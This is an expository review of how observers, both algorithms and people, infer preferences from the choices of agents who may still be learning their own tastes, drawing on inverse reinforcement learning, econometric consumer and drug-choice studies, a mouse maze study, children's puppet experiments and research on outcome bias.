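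The calculation also treats an experienced Sally's departures from her favourite as independent slips. Economists often explain such departures differently. Econometric models assume that the person sees relevant facts that the observer doesn't, so a perfectly rational choice looks random from outside (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Sally might have a cold, for example, and want something spicy. If the cold lasts a week, her choices that week are not independent, and counting each one as fresh evidence would make the observer too confident. He would also have to add possibilities to his table if her tastes might have changed or she might be exploring.

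### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

A computer can do the same calculation over far more possibilities. In an influential paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer what an agent wants together with what it believes and how it plans. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had already published a model in 2011 that inferred beliefs and preferences jointly. The 2015 paper's main addition was to combine false beliefs with a second source of error, temptation.

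Their agent walks around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. It is Boltzmann-rational, with a constant $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, and it compares actions by their expected utility, which includes what it expects to gain later:

$$EU(s,a) = U(s,a) + E\big[EU(s',a')\big]$$

Here $U$ is the immediate utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. If the agent does not know the true state, it averages its expected utility over a probability distribution $p(s)$ of possible states, and updates that distribution by Bayes' rule when it sees something new.

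Hyperbolic discounting models temptation by dividing a utility that is $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. Suppose $k = 1$, a donut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 10. When the donut is four steps away and the cafe six, their discounted utilities are 6/5 = 1.2 and 10/7 ≈ 1.4, so the agent sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the cafe is still two steps away. The discounted utilities are now 6 and 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the agent goes in for a donut.

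Evans and colleagues distinguish agents that foresee this reversal from agents that do not. Alice does not. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth foresees it and takes a longer route to the cafe. (The paper calls Alice "Naive", but unlike Sally she knows what she likes and fails only to predict her own behaviour.)

The observer's task is to work back from a path to the agent's full description $\theta$, which consists of its utilities, its beliefs $p(s)$, its discount rate $k$, its noise level $\alpha$ and whether it discounts and foresees its reversals:

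$$P(\theta \mid a_0, \ldots, a_T) \propto P(a_0, \ldots, a_T \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The program gives each component a uniform prior over a limited range, divides the continuous components into a grid and adds up the probabilities exactly.

Beth's path shows why the components have to be inferred together. Suppose there is also a closed noodle shop, and the observer does not know whether Beth knows it is closed. She may have taken the long route to avoid donuts, or she may have been heading for noodles and settled for the cafe. If she firmly believed the shop was open, her path is most probable when she also likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her path is no evidence of how much she likes noodles. An observer who fixed her beliefs in advance would miss one of these explanations.

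In another scenario, an agent goes to the donut shop twice and to the cafe once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, although counting choices would suggest a preference for donuts. Temptation can explain both visits to the donut shop, and the third path looks like a deliberate detour to avoid the shop. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

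### How people explained the same paths

Evans and colleagues then showed the paths to people. In the first experiment, 120 participants had seen the agent go to the cafe twice before and knew that it had accurate information. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

The second experiment removed this background information and asked people to write their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. Many now suggested false beliefs. One participant thought the agent did not know about a closer donut shop, and another thought it had headed for the noodle shop and found it closed. For each path, people and the model agreed on which three of the four types of explanation were most plausible, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The model did so because temptation explains the paths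 only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the agent choose donuts twice and the cafe once, and 54 per cent thought it preferred the cafe. This is close to the model's 0.59, but an even split is also within the paper's margin of error of 7 percentage points. The result therefore supports the claim that people do not simply count choices more strongly than the claim that they reason as the model does. Agreement with people also does not prove that an inference is correct, because the agents were fictional and nobody could check their true preferences. The paper calls for other ways of evaluating such algorithms.

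### Later work

Evans and Stuhlmüller later wrote an online book with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, containing agent models that readers can run and edit. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford announced the book. Other researchers have looked for conditions under which an observer can more reliably separate an agent's wants from its beliefs.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers an observer who watches a person make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and tries to infer how she weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Her preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. A doctor with perfect tests would treat every sick patient and no healthy ones, however she weighed the two mistakes. If her tests leave her uncertain, and she treats at a 20 per cent chance of disease but not at 10 per cent, she must regard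 a missed case as between four and nine times as bad as a needless treatment. This calculation requires the observer to know the probabilities the doctor used, but Sally's observer has to infer the ones Sally used.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) do not rely on that knowledge. They consider a person who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. She wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure. She therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. An AI system that assumes she knows the layout may conclude that she values the left edge for its own sake.

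To avoid this, the model scores a clip by the rewards along the way plus a separate term, $V$, for the future reward she expects from the robot's final position:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

If two clips end on the same square, $V$ cancels out, and her choice between them depends only on $r$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward function recovered this way ranks possible futures as she does, even if her beliefs about the grid are false. They assume that some reward function describes her preferences over whole futures, and that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines will follow it. If she is wrong about how much she will enjoy the treasure, $r$ includes that mistake, because it is part of her preferences.

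More recent systems use language models to extend this inference beyond grids. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the observer is planning a surprise party for a woman who chooses Thai food only once, because circumstances lead her to eat other things at other times. The system considers her possible tastes and estimates how likely each would make her choices, given the circumstances. It assigned a probability of 0.37 to the hypotheses that matched two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 0.05 for a language model without the explicit inference. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes several related systems and adds a separate record of what each person could have seen or heard.

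Most of this work concerns beliefs about the world. In 2017, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues noted that computational models of how people understand minds did not yet include people's beliefs about their own desires. Evans and colleagues' agent can discover that the noodle shop is closed but not that it dislikes noodles. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list their approach among those that assume a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time.

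The same mathematics could represent a learner if the unknown state $s$ included her own tastes. Her belief $p(s)$ would then contain her value estimates, and she would update them each time she tried a food. This would make the observer's problem harder, because he can check whether the noodle shop is open, but he would have to infer both how much Sally likes noodles and how much she thinks she does from the same few choices.

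## Telling learning apart from changed tastes, exploration and error

When Sally chose A and then B, the observer had to decide only whether she had known her own tastes at the start. But her tastes may also have changed, or she may have been exploring, made a slip or faced a different situation. Learning and these four alternatives all fit the switch, but they predict different later choices.

| Why she moved from A to B | What she does later | What would set this explanation apart |
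|---|---|---|
| She learned that B is better | Settles on B and switches less and less | She switches after disappointing rewards |
| Her tastes changed | Drifts, and experience does not slow the drift | Her choices change even after a break in which she tried nothing |
| She was exploring | Returns to A unless B turns out well | She explores less when few choices remain |
| She slipped | Returns to A at once, with other slips scattered at random | Her slips do not depend on earlier rewards |
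| The situation changed | Stays with B while the new situation lasts | She returns to A when the old situation does |

A few more choices are usually enough to tell a slip from learning. Suppose Sally picks her current favourite 90 per cent of the time. Her chance of picking B again is 0.1 if she still prefers A and 0.9 if she has come to prefer B, so the odds that she now prefers B rise ninefold with each further B. But she would also keep choosing B if her tastes had changed, so a run of Bs does not show that she learned.

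A break from the options can help tell learning apart from changed tastes. In the bandit model, a learner's estimate of an option's value changes only when she tries it. If Sally goes three months without either snack and comes back with a new favourite, she did not learn that preference from eating them. She may, however, have forgotten some of what she knew. *Learning Models* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2013), a survey of economists' work on consumers who learn, describes a model that includes forgetting.

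A learner has no reason to explore on her last choice, so on the last night of a holiday a diner orders the dish she expects to enjoy most. But a diner who sometimes orders the wrong dish by mistake is as likely to do so on the last night as on the first.

Slips are harder to separate from small changes in the situation that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that if these unseen influences are independent each time and follow the extreme-value distribution, a careful chooser follows the Boltzmann formula exactly. The observer then cannot tell from choice frequencies whether Sally was careless or had a reason that the observer missed.

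A lasting influence on someone's choices can look like a taste. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that someone who seems to prefer staying at home may lack childcare or usable transport. Expectations about other people also affect choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses games in which a move can gain or lose value because the player's expectations about a partner change, while the player's preferences stay the same.

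### Shoppers choosing a detergent

Shoppers who keep buying the same brand of detergent may have liked it from the start, or they may have tried it, found it good and decided not to risk another. Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, modelled shoppers who learn in the second way. Ching and colleagues describe the data, which cover the purchases of 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, over 51 weeks. Meters on the households' televisions recorded their exposure to advertising. Three of the seven brands were launched during the wider study period, so some were less familiar than others.

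In the model, a shopper has a normally distributed belief about each brand's quality. She revises it by Bayes' rule when she uses the brand or sees an advertisement for it. Write $V_0$ for the variance of her initial belief, and $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ for the noise in one use and one advertisement. After $n$ uses and $m$ advertisements, the variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{1/V_0 + n/\sigma_u^2 + m/\sigma_a^2}$$

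If she is risk-averse, she avoids brands with a large $V$ and stays loyal to familiar ones. If she plans ahead, she also has a reason to explore unfamiliar ones.

The model identifies learning by comparing households with different amounts of experience. Households that know all the brands well have little left to learn, so their choices show how good the brands are and how much price matters. Less experienced households choose differently, and the difference shows how uncertain they were at first and how noisy the information from each use is. For example, if one use changes a household's behaviour a lot, the household must have been very uncertain beforehand and that use must have been very informative.

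The estimates imply that shoppers were risk-averse, had fairly precise beliefs even about new brands, and learned much more from using a detergent than from an advertisement. The learning model also predicted purchases better than a standard "loyalty" model, which uses a weighted average of past purchases. The evidence for exploration was weaker, because allowing shoppers to plan ahead improved the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by only 6 points. Ching and colleagues suggest that detergent buyers had too little left to learn for exploration to make much difference.

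These results depend on the model's assumptions about how households differ. Suppose 45 per cent of households buy A twice, 45 per cent buy B twice and 5 per cent switch in each direction. They may all have been indifferent at first, picked a brand at random, liked it nine times out of ten and switched only if they did not. But the same figures would appear without any learning if half the households bought A about 95 per cent of the time and the other half bought B about 95 per cent of the time.

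A third purchase would help distinguish these two explanations. With fixed tastes, the sequences ABB and BAB are equally common. If households learn as described, ABB is nine times as common, because BAB requires two disappointments in a row. However, tastes could still explain this difference if each household's tastes changed on their own timetable. Ching and colleagues cite a 1984 result by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain that sufficiently flexible differences between households can always account for any apparent effect of past experience. No test can therefore detect learning without some assumption about how people differ.

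Even with such assumptions, choosing between models can be hard. A learning model and a model of shoppers who stock up at low prices fitted almost the same data about equally well. The choice is easier when an outside event starts the learning at a known time. Ching and colleagues studied purchases of nappies, a market that most parents enter when their first child is born. They found that learning and exploration were important there, and that stocking up was much less important.

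### Ulcer patients in Rome

Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, followed 34,972 patients in Rome who received anti-ulcer drugs between mid-1990 and the end of 1992. More than half received only one prescription. Among those who received eight, 10.0 per cent changed drug at the second prescription, 8.8 per cent at the third and 3.1 per cent at the fourth. The figure then rose to between 5.7 and 10.0 per cent for later prescriptions. The early changes may be exploration and the later ones may come from patients learning that a drug does not work for them, but Crawford and Shum call this pattern "merely suggestive". Patients who need eight prescriptions are, by definition, those whom the drugs did not cure quickly.

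In their model, doctor and patient act as a single learner that plans ahead. Each drug has two unknown values for each patient, how well it relieves her symptoms and how much it improves her chance of recovery. The doctor's first diagnosis places her in one of four types, which differ in severity of illness and expected response to each drug. The model can therefore explain some differences in choice by what doctors already knew.

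Several features of the data identify learning:

- **Early and late choices.** First prescriptions reflect what doctors expect, while late prescriptions reflect how the drugs have worked for a particular patient. If a drug worked equally well for everyone of the same type, market shares would be the same late in treatment as at the start. The difference between them therefore shows how much patients vary.
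- **Repeat prescriptions.** The model assumes that expectations are right on average, so a first try disappoints as often as it pleases. Without risk aversion, patients would repeat a drug no more often than they had chosen it in the first place. They actually repeated it far more often, which the model attributes to risk aversion.
- **Recoveries.** The length of treatment shows how well the drugs cured patients, so the observer sees part of the reward as well as the choices.

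Patients differed a great deal, but they learned quickly. For ranitidine, the market leader, the initial variance in expected symptom relief was 2.48 and the noise variance of one prescription was about 1.00. By the formula above, one prescription reduces the variance to $1/(1/2.48 + 1/1.00) \approx 0.71$, a fall of about 70 per cent.

Crawford and Shum also simulated patients who knew from the start how well each drug would suit them. The average number of different drugs per patient rose from 1.4 to 1.9, because patients no longer avoided other drugs for being unfamiliar. A few very long treatments may account for part of the increase, since they gave patients more chances to switch. Sally's switch was evidence that she did not know her tastes, but the calculation left out risk aversion. Among risk-averse people, those who know their options well may switch more than those who do not.

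### Letting the reward drift

Both economic models hold an option's true value fixed for each person, at least over the period studied, and let beliefs change. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, do the opposite and let the reward itself change. They call its building blocks goal maps. Each map $u_k$ assigns a reward to every place $s$ in a maze, and the animal's reward at time $t$ is a weighted sum of the maps:

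$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}$$

The small random steps $\epsilon_{k,t}$ let each weight drift. The animal chooses by a version of the Boltzmann rule that takes later rewards into account. The method alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights until they explain the observed paths as well as possible.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which two groups of ten mice explored a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could find water at one end point. The method recovered two reward maps from 200 of this group's trips, one for the water and one for home. The water was more attractive at the start of a trip, and home became more attractive after about six seconds. The other group had no water in the maze, and the method recovered one map for home and one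 for exploring. In both groups, the method predicted held-out trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

A learner's value estimate can look very like a drifting reward. Suppose her initial belief about an option has variance 1 and each try has noise variance 1. After $n$ tries, the variance of her belief is $1/(n+1)$. The expected squared change in her estimate at the $n$-th try equals the fall in variance:

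$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

These changes are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they never add up to more than 1. As in a random walk, each change is unpredictable from the learner's earlier estimates, but the changes shrink with experience. In Ashwood and colleagues' model, the typical step size stays the same. An observer could therefore try to separate learning from drift by comparing early changes with late ones. This would fail if the true values were changing, because a good learner would have to keep revising her estimates.

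The mouse study's data could not support this comparison because the mice's early trips were missing. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, which removed roughly the first 25 for each animal. They considered this an advantage because they were not studying learning. The method also fits one set of weights to all the selected trips in a group, so it can show change within a typical trip but not between the first hour and the last.

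The change within trips looks more like an effect of thirst and tiredness than of learning. A mouse that had learned to prefer home would not have to relearn this on every trip. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the analysis selected similar trips and gave them the same weights. A better test would fit the model separately to early and late trips, including the first 25. If the mice were learning, the water's attraction should rise over the first trips and then level off.

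A third possibility is that the reward rule stays fixed and makes water worth less to a mouse that has already drunk on that trip. A model could capture this by recording whether the mouse has drunk.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

With enough freedom, an observer can explain any behaviour in many ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. They represent an agent by a reward function $R$, which says what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what it wants into behaviour. For a learner, the planner includes her learning rule and her mistakes. The argument has five steps:

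1. Suppose the observer knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$, which gives its choice in every possible situation. More observation can then add nothing.
2. Any reward function can explain this policy if the planner is strange enough. For example, one planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
3. The observer might then prefer the simplest pair $(p, R)$, meaning the pair that the shortest computer program can describe. But every pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to produce it, and some absurd pairs contain hardly anything more.
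4. If a pair $(p, R)$ explains the policy, so does its reverse, $(-p, -R)$, an agent that wants the opposite and pursues it perversely. The two descriptions are about equally long.
5. A description that people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to say which choices are mistakes and how large they are.

The three absurd pairs all fit the diner's orders perfectly. She may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. She may want exactly what she orders on each visit, including laksa on the first and dumplings after a bad bowl. Or she may want the opposite and always order what she wants least.

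The fifth step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person. But the reversed pair is a problem even without this step. If every extra bit of description halves a pair's prior probability, a pair that is ten bits shorter has about a thousand times the prior probability. The shorter pair is not necessarily the true one, because a program that looks for the worst option need not be longer than one that looks for the best.

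The argument also depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true pair has a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, where simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. This restriction seems fair, because choosing a language that favours the true pair would require already knowing which pair is true.

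They conclude that observers need normative assumptions, or assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as good reasoning. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Much less is uncertain when the observer knows how the agent reasons. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the result for an agent that plans optimally, apart from random influences of a known kind. If the observer also knows how actions change the situation and how much the agent discounts the future, two reward functions that produce the same choices can differ only by

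$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + h(s) - d\,E[h(s')]$$

Here $h$ is any function of the situation, $s'$ is the next situation and $d$ is the discount factor. In a bandit, the situation is always the same, so the extra terms add the same constant to every option. The observer can then tell how much better one option is than another, but not how good either is.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes less. It supposes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and that acquiring information has some unknown cost. The paper gives a set of inequalities that can be satisfied by some utilities and costs exactly when the agent's behaviour fits this description. If no solution exists, an observer can reject the description. Otherwise, the observer gets a set of possible utilities and costs.

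### Assumptions, rewards and stated expectations

One way forward is to assume something about how the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume either that the agent is a no-regret learner or that her choices approach Boltzmann-rational choice. Suppose the diner eventually orders laksa almost every time. If she really preferred dumplings, her average regret would not shrink, so the no-regret assumption rules out the reversed explanation. She might still like all the dishes equally, because then no choice would cause regret. The observer therefore also has to assume that she likes some dishes more than others.

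Seeing the rewards would help too. If the diner changes dishes mainly after bad meals, she is probably learning, since slips and drifting tastes shouldn't depend so closely on how good her last meal was. Ching and colleagues describe studies that use clinical trial results and patients' diaries to measure what doctors and patients learned. But the observer still has to know what counts as a reward. For example, we can judge how well a drug served a patient by her recovery only if we assume that she wanted to recover.

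The observer can also ask the agent what she expects. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 for collecting people's expectations as probabilities, because the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. If the diner orders dumplings after saying she expects to enjoy laksa more, she may be exploring or have made a mistake, but she is not making a greedy choice. If her stated chance of enjoying laksa falls from 50 to 33 per cent after a bad bowl, her answers match those of a learner with the Beta beliefs described earlier.

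Ching and colleagues describe a 2005 study of computer buyers, who rated each brand several times before buying. The researchers treated the ratings as noisy measures of the buyers' beliefs. If a source of information changed the ratings a lot, the buyers must have considered it accurate. In another study, researchers asked patients whether they had changed drugs because of side effects or because the drug did not work.

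Such answers are evidence, but the observer has to decide how much to trust them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people judged their own values differently when the order of the questions changed.

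## How children and adults interpret a learner's choices

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer must assume something about people to infer what they want. We make such inferences every day, and psychologists have tried to find out what assumptions people rely on. One proposal is the naive utility calculus, the reasoning about rewards and costs behind the earlier example of Sally and the orange. In their 2016 paper, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that it describes how people explain actions, not how they act. They compare it to our everyday sense of physics, which is too simple but works well enough for most purposes. Real people often fail to maximise utility, so an observer who applies the theory perfectly can still misjudge them.

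By the age of five, children consider the effort a choice requires when they interpret it. In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally close, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet chose each food once, yet the children recognised that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both equally. The experimenter put the crackers on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. Neither puppet had tried to climb, but when the children were asked which one couldn't, they picked the one that preferred crackers.

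Unlike these puppets, whose tastes were settled, a learner has yet to discover what she likes. In 2017, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues published seven experiments testing whether four- and five-year-olds take this into account. They recruited the children at a museum and tested 16 in each condition.

### Unfamiliar fruit

In the first experiment, the experimenter showed each child two puppets and pictures of two unusual fruits, rambutans and African cucumbers. One puppet, Anne, had tasted both fruits before, and the other, Sally, had never seen them. Both picked a rambutan and took a bite. One said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!", and the child had to say which puppet had said what. All 16 children answered that Anne had said "Yum!"

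The children seem to have understood that each puppet chose what she expected to like, and that Anne's expectation was more reliable. An observer who thinks that people always choose what they will actually enjoy most would have had to guess which puppet was more likely to say "Yuck!" Both puppets knew what was on offer and both chose the rambutan, so on this view both should have liked it.

The second experiment reversed the question. The children heard which puppet said "Yum!" and which said "Yuck!", and had to work out which one had not known the taste of rambutans until that day. Twelve of the 16 correctly named the puppet who said "Yuck!" The researchers repeated the experiment with 16 new children, and 12 were right again. If all 32 had been guessing, the chance of 24 or more correct answers would have been less than 0.5%.

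In the third experiment, nobody said "Yum!" or "Yuck!" The children knew that Anne had tasted the fruits before and Sally had not. They were told that one of them had taken a bite and then switched to wanting the other fruit, and 15 of the 16 children thought it was Sally. In the fourth experiment, the children saw which puppet changed her mind and had to say which one had been ignorant. Thirteen of the 16 chose the puppet who switched.

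These two results are especially informative because the children never learned whether either puppet enjoyed her fruit, so they could not succeed just by matching one good thing, knowledge, with another, a pleasant taste. But they may have been thinking about exploration as well as disappointment. When Jara-Ettinger and colleagues first reported the four fruit experiments at a 2015 conference, they noted that children may expect naive agents to find exploring more rewarding, in which case Sally might switch even if she liked the rambutan.

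### Hidden stairs

The fruits were equally easy to get. The other three experiments made one choice harder by putting a puppet-sized flight of 20 stairs behind one of two doors.

In the fifth experiment, a tomato was at the top of the stairs behind a red door, and an ear of corn was within easy reach behind a yellow one. Both puppets knew which food was behind which door, but only one had peeked and seen the stairs. Both chose the tomato. Fourteen of the 16 children said the puppet who had peeked was the one who really liked tomatoes. She had chosen the tomato knowing she would have to climb the stairs.

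The puppet who peeked had also been more active, which might have drawn the children's attention to her. So the researchers ran a control condition with the stairs behind the corn's door, which made the tomato the easy choice. Only nine of 16 children picked the puppet who had peeked.

The sixth experiment used two identical tomatoes, one at the top of the stairs and one within reach. Each puppet chose a different door, and 14 of 16 children said that the puppet who chose the door with the stairs had not known about the stairs. In the control condition, the tomato was at the foot of the stairs, so the puppet did not need to climb them, and 10 of 16 children said the same of the puppet who chose that door.

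In the seventh, both puppets chose the tomato before looking behind either door. One then peeked and saw the stairs in front of the tomato. The children learned that one of the puppets had switched to the corn, and 13 of 16 thought it was the one who had peeked. When the stairs were behind the corn's door instead, so peeking gave the puppet no reason to switch, 8 of 16 chose the one who had peeked.

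| Experiment | What the children had to infer | Expected answer | Same answer in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who liked the fruit | 16 of 16 | – |
| 2 | Who had been ignorant, from who disliked it | 12 of 16, twice | – |
| 3 | Who changed her mind | 15 of 16 | – |
| 4 | Who had been ignorant, from who changed her mind | 13 of 16 | – |
| 5 | Who really likes tomatoes | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| 6 | Who did not know about the stairs | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
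| 7 | Who changed her mind after one puppet saw the stairs | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

### Did the children use a shortcut?

The children did better than chance in each test condition and no better than chance in each control. The controls are less convincing than they look, though, because the two conditions never differed significantly from each other (p = 0.11, 0.22 and 0.14). Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that they designed the controls only to rule out superficial explanations, such as a preference for the more active puppet. If the children had been picking that puppet, they would have done so in both conditions.

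This reply only partly succeeds, because a group of 16 is too small to show that a preference is absent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fifth experiment's control runs from 31 to 81 per cent, so the children may still have had a fairly strong preference for the active puppet. The three experiments are more persuasive together. Across them, 41 of 48 children gave the expected answer in the test conditions, and 27 of 48 gave the same answer in the controls (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.003). Combining the results after the fact mixes three different questions, but it suggests that the children paid attention to where the stairs mattered.

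A more serious objection is that the children may have used the simple rule that ignorant people get things wrong. In a 1996 study by Ted Ruffman, children seemed to think that someone who didn't know the colour of a hidden sweet must have a false belief about it. A child using this rule could reason, without thinking about expected reward, that Sally is ignorant, so she must have chosen badly and then said "Yuck!" or changed her mind.

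Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that later studies by other researchers suggest children use this rule in few situations, if at all. They also argue that the rule makes the wrong prediction for the fifth experiment's control. Under the rule, the ignorant puppet must be wrong about the stairs, so she must think they lead to the tomato. She chose the tomato anyway, so the children should have concluded that she really liked tomatoes, but only seven of 16 did.

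Third, the researchers modelled each account and compared how well the models fitted the children's answers. Both models included a noise level to allow for careless answers. When the researchers estimated this level from the share of children who failed the memory questions, the expected-utility account was over 1,000 times more likely than the rule. When they used the best-fitting noise level for each model, the ratio fell to 12, and the level for the rule was twice as high. The ratio fell so far because wrong answers count less against the rule if children are often careless. A ratio of 12 is still fairly good evidence, since it would raise someone's confidence in the expected-utility account from 50 to about 92 per cent.

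However, an online survey of adults complicates the second reply. The adults agreed with the children in the fifth experiment's test condition, but in the control they said that the ignorant puppet had the stronger preference for tomatoes. Their answer is sensible because the ignorant puppet thought both foods were equally easy to get, so she must have expected to like the tomato more, while the puppet who had peeked may just have wanted to avoid the stairs. Expected-utility reasoning and the rule therefore both favour the ignorant puppet in the control, and the children's answers fit neither well.

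Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain that the control requires a harder inference. In the test condition, the informed puppet could have climbed only because she preferred tomatoes. In the control, she might have preferred tomatoes, liked both foods equally, or preferred corn but not enough to climb for it.

A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose that each puppet's preference for tomatoes over corn is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and that climbing the stairs lowers her reward by 4. Suppose also that "really likes tomatoes" means a preference above 4, and that exactly one puppet has such a preference. In the test condition it must be the informed puppet, because she would not otherwise have climbed. In the control, the ignorant puppet is only twice as likely as the informed one to be the puppet who really likes tomatoes. A group of 16 children who sometimes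 lost track could easily miss such a weak clue.

*Ignorance = doing what is reasonable* (Aboody, Flowers and colleagues, 2019) tested the rule more directly. Two puppets learned that a red button made a toy play music. Each then tried another toy that looked the same. One pressed the red button and the other pressed a black one, and both toys played. The experimenter explained that one puppet had secretly played with all the toys beforehand, and asked which one.

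The rule does not distinguish the puppets here, because both succeeded. But an observer who expects ignorant people to rely on their experience should suspect that the puppet who pressed the black button knew more, since nothing it had seen gave it a reason to press that button. Nine of 24 four-year-olds chose that puppet, compared with 16 of 24 five-year-olds and 17 of 24 six-year-olds. In a second experiment, both puppets pressed buttons that did not work, and only the six-year-olds reliably said that the puppet who had ignored past experience knew more.

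These results are evidence that older children don't rely on the rule, but they don't rule it out for four-year-olds. A child using the rule would have to guess whenever both puppets did equally well, and the four-year-olds' answers were close to chance. That could also be because the task was too hard for them. The 2017 experiments combined four- and five-year-olds, so some of the youngest children may have reached the right answers by using the rule.

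### How adults judge decisions

Adults can separate expected from realised reward in the puppet stories, but often fail to when they judge how good a decision was. In the standard demonstration, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3, "incorrect and inexcusable", to 3, "clearly correct".

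In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the reasons for operating were the same. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. Each student rated both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect.

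The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment using gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could have no extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

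Students might also have used "bad decision" to mean a decision that turned out badly. A further experiment checked this by counting only ratings from students who said, when asked, that the outcome should not affect how they rated the decision. The effect was smaller, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, but still statistically significant.

In the last experiment, the decision-maker could learn. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision making to imagine that another student would choose twice between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was ordinary, with equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mixture. In two of the four conditions, the student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one, winning both times in one condition and losing both times in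 the other.

If the student began with a uniform belief about the mystery deck, the share of red cards they expected in it would change as the diner's Beta means did, rising from 1/2 to 2/3 after a red card or falling to 1/3 after a black one. The student who won should therefore have stayed with the mystery deck, while the one who lost was right to switch. But the participants judged the two students the opposite way. After the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

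Many participants also mistook sensible exploration for poor judgement, criticising the student for choosing the mystery deck at all, especially after a loss. Starting with that deck was the better plan. Both decks gave the same chance of winning on the first draw, but only a draw from the mystery deck could help the student choose a deck for the second. A student who starts with the mystery deck and then follows the evidence can expect 1.08 wins in two draws, compared with 1 for a student who starts with the ordinary deck.

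*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Both effects are large, at 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations.

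The replication also changes how we should interpret the bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. In the replication, most people said outcomes should count, and only 44 said they should not. Those 44 still rated decisions higher when they turned out well (1.71 against 0.96), so some people break their own rule. But most participants seem to have had a different idea of what makes a decision good, and the experiment cannot show that they would give it up if someone explained the distinction.

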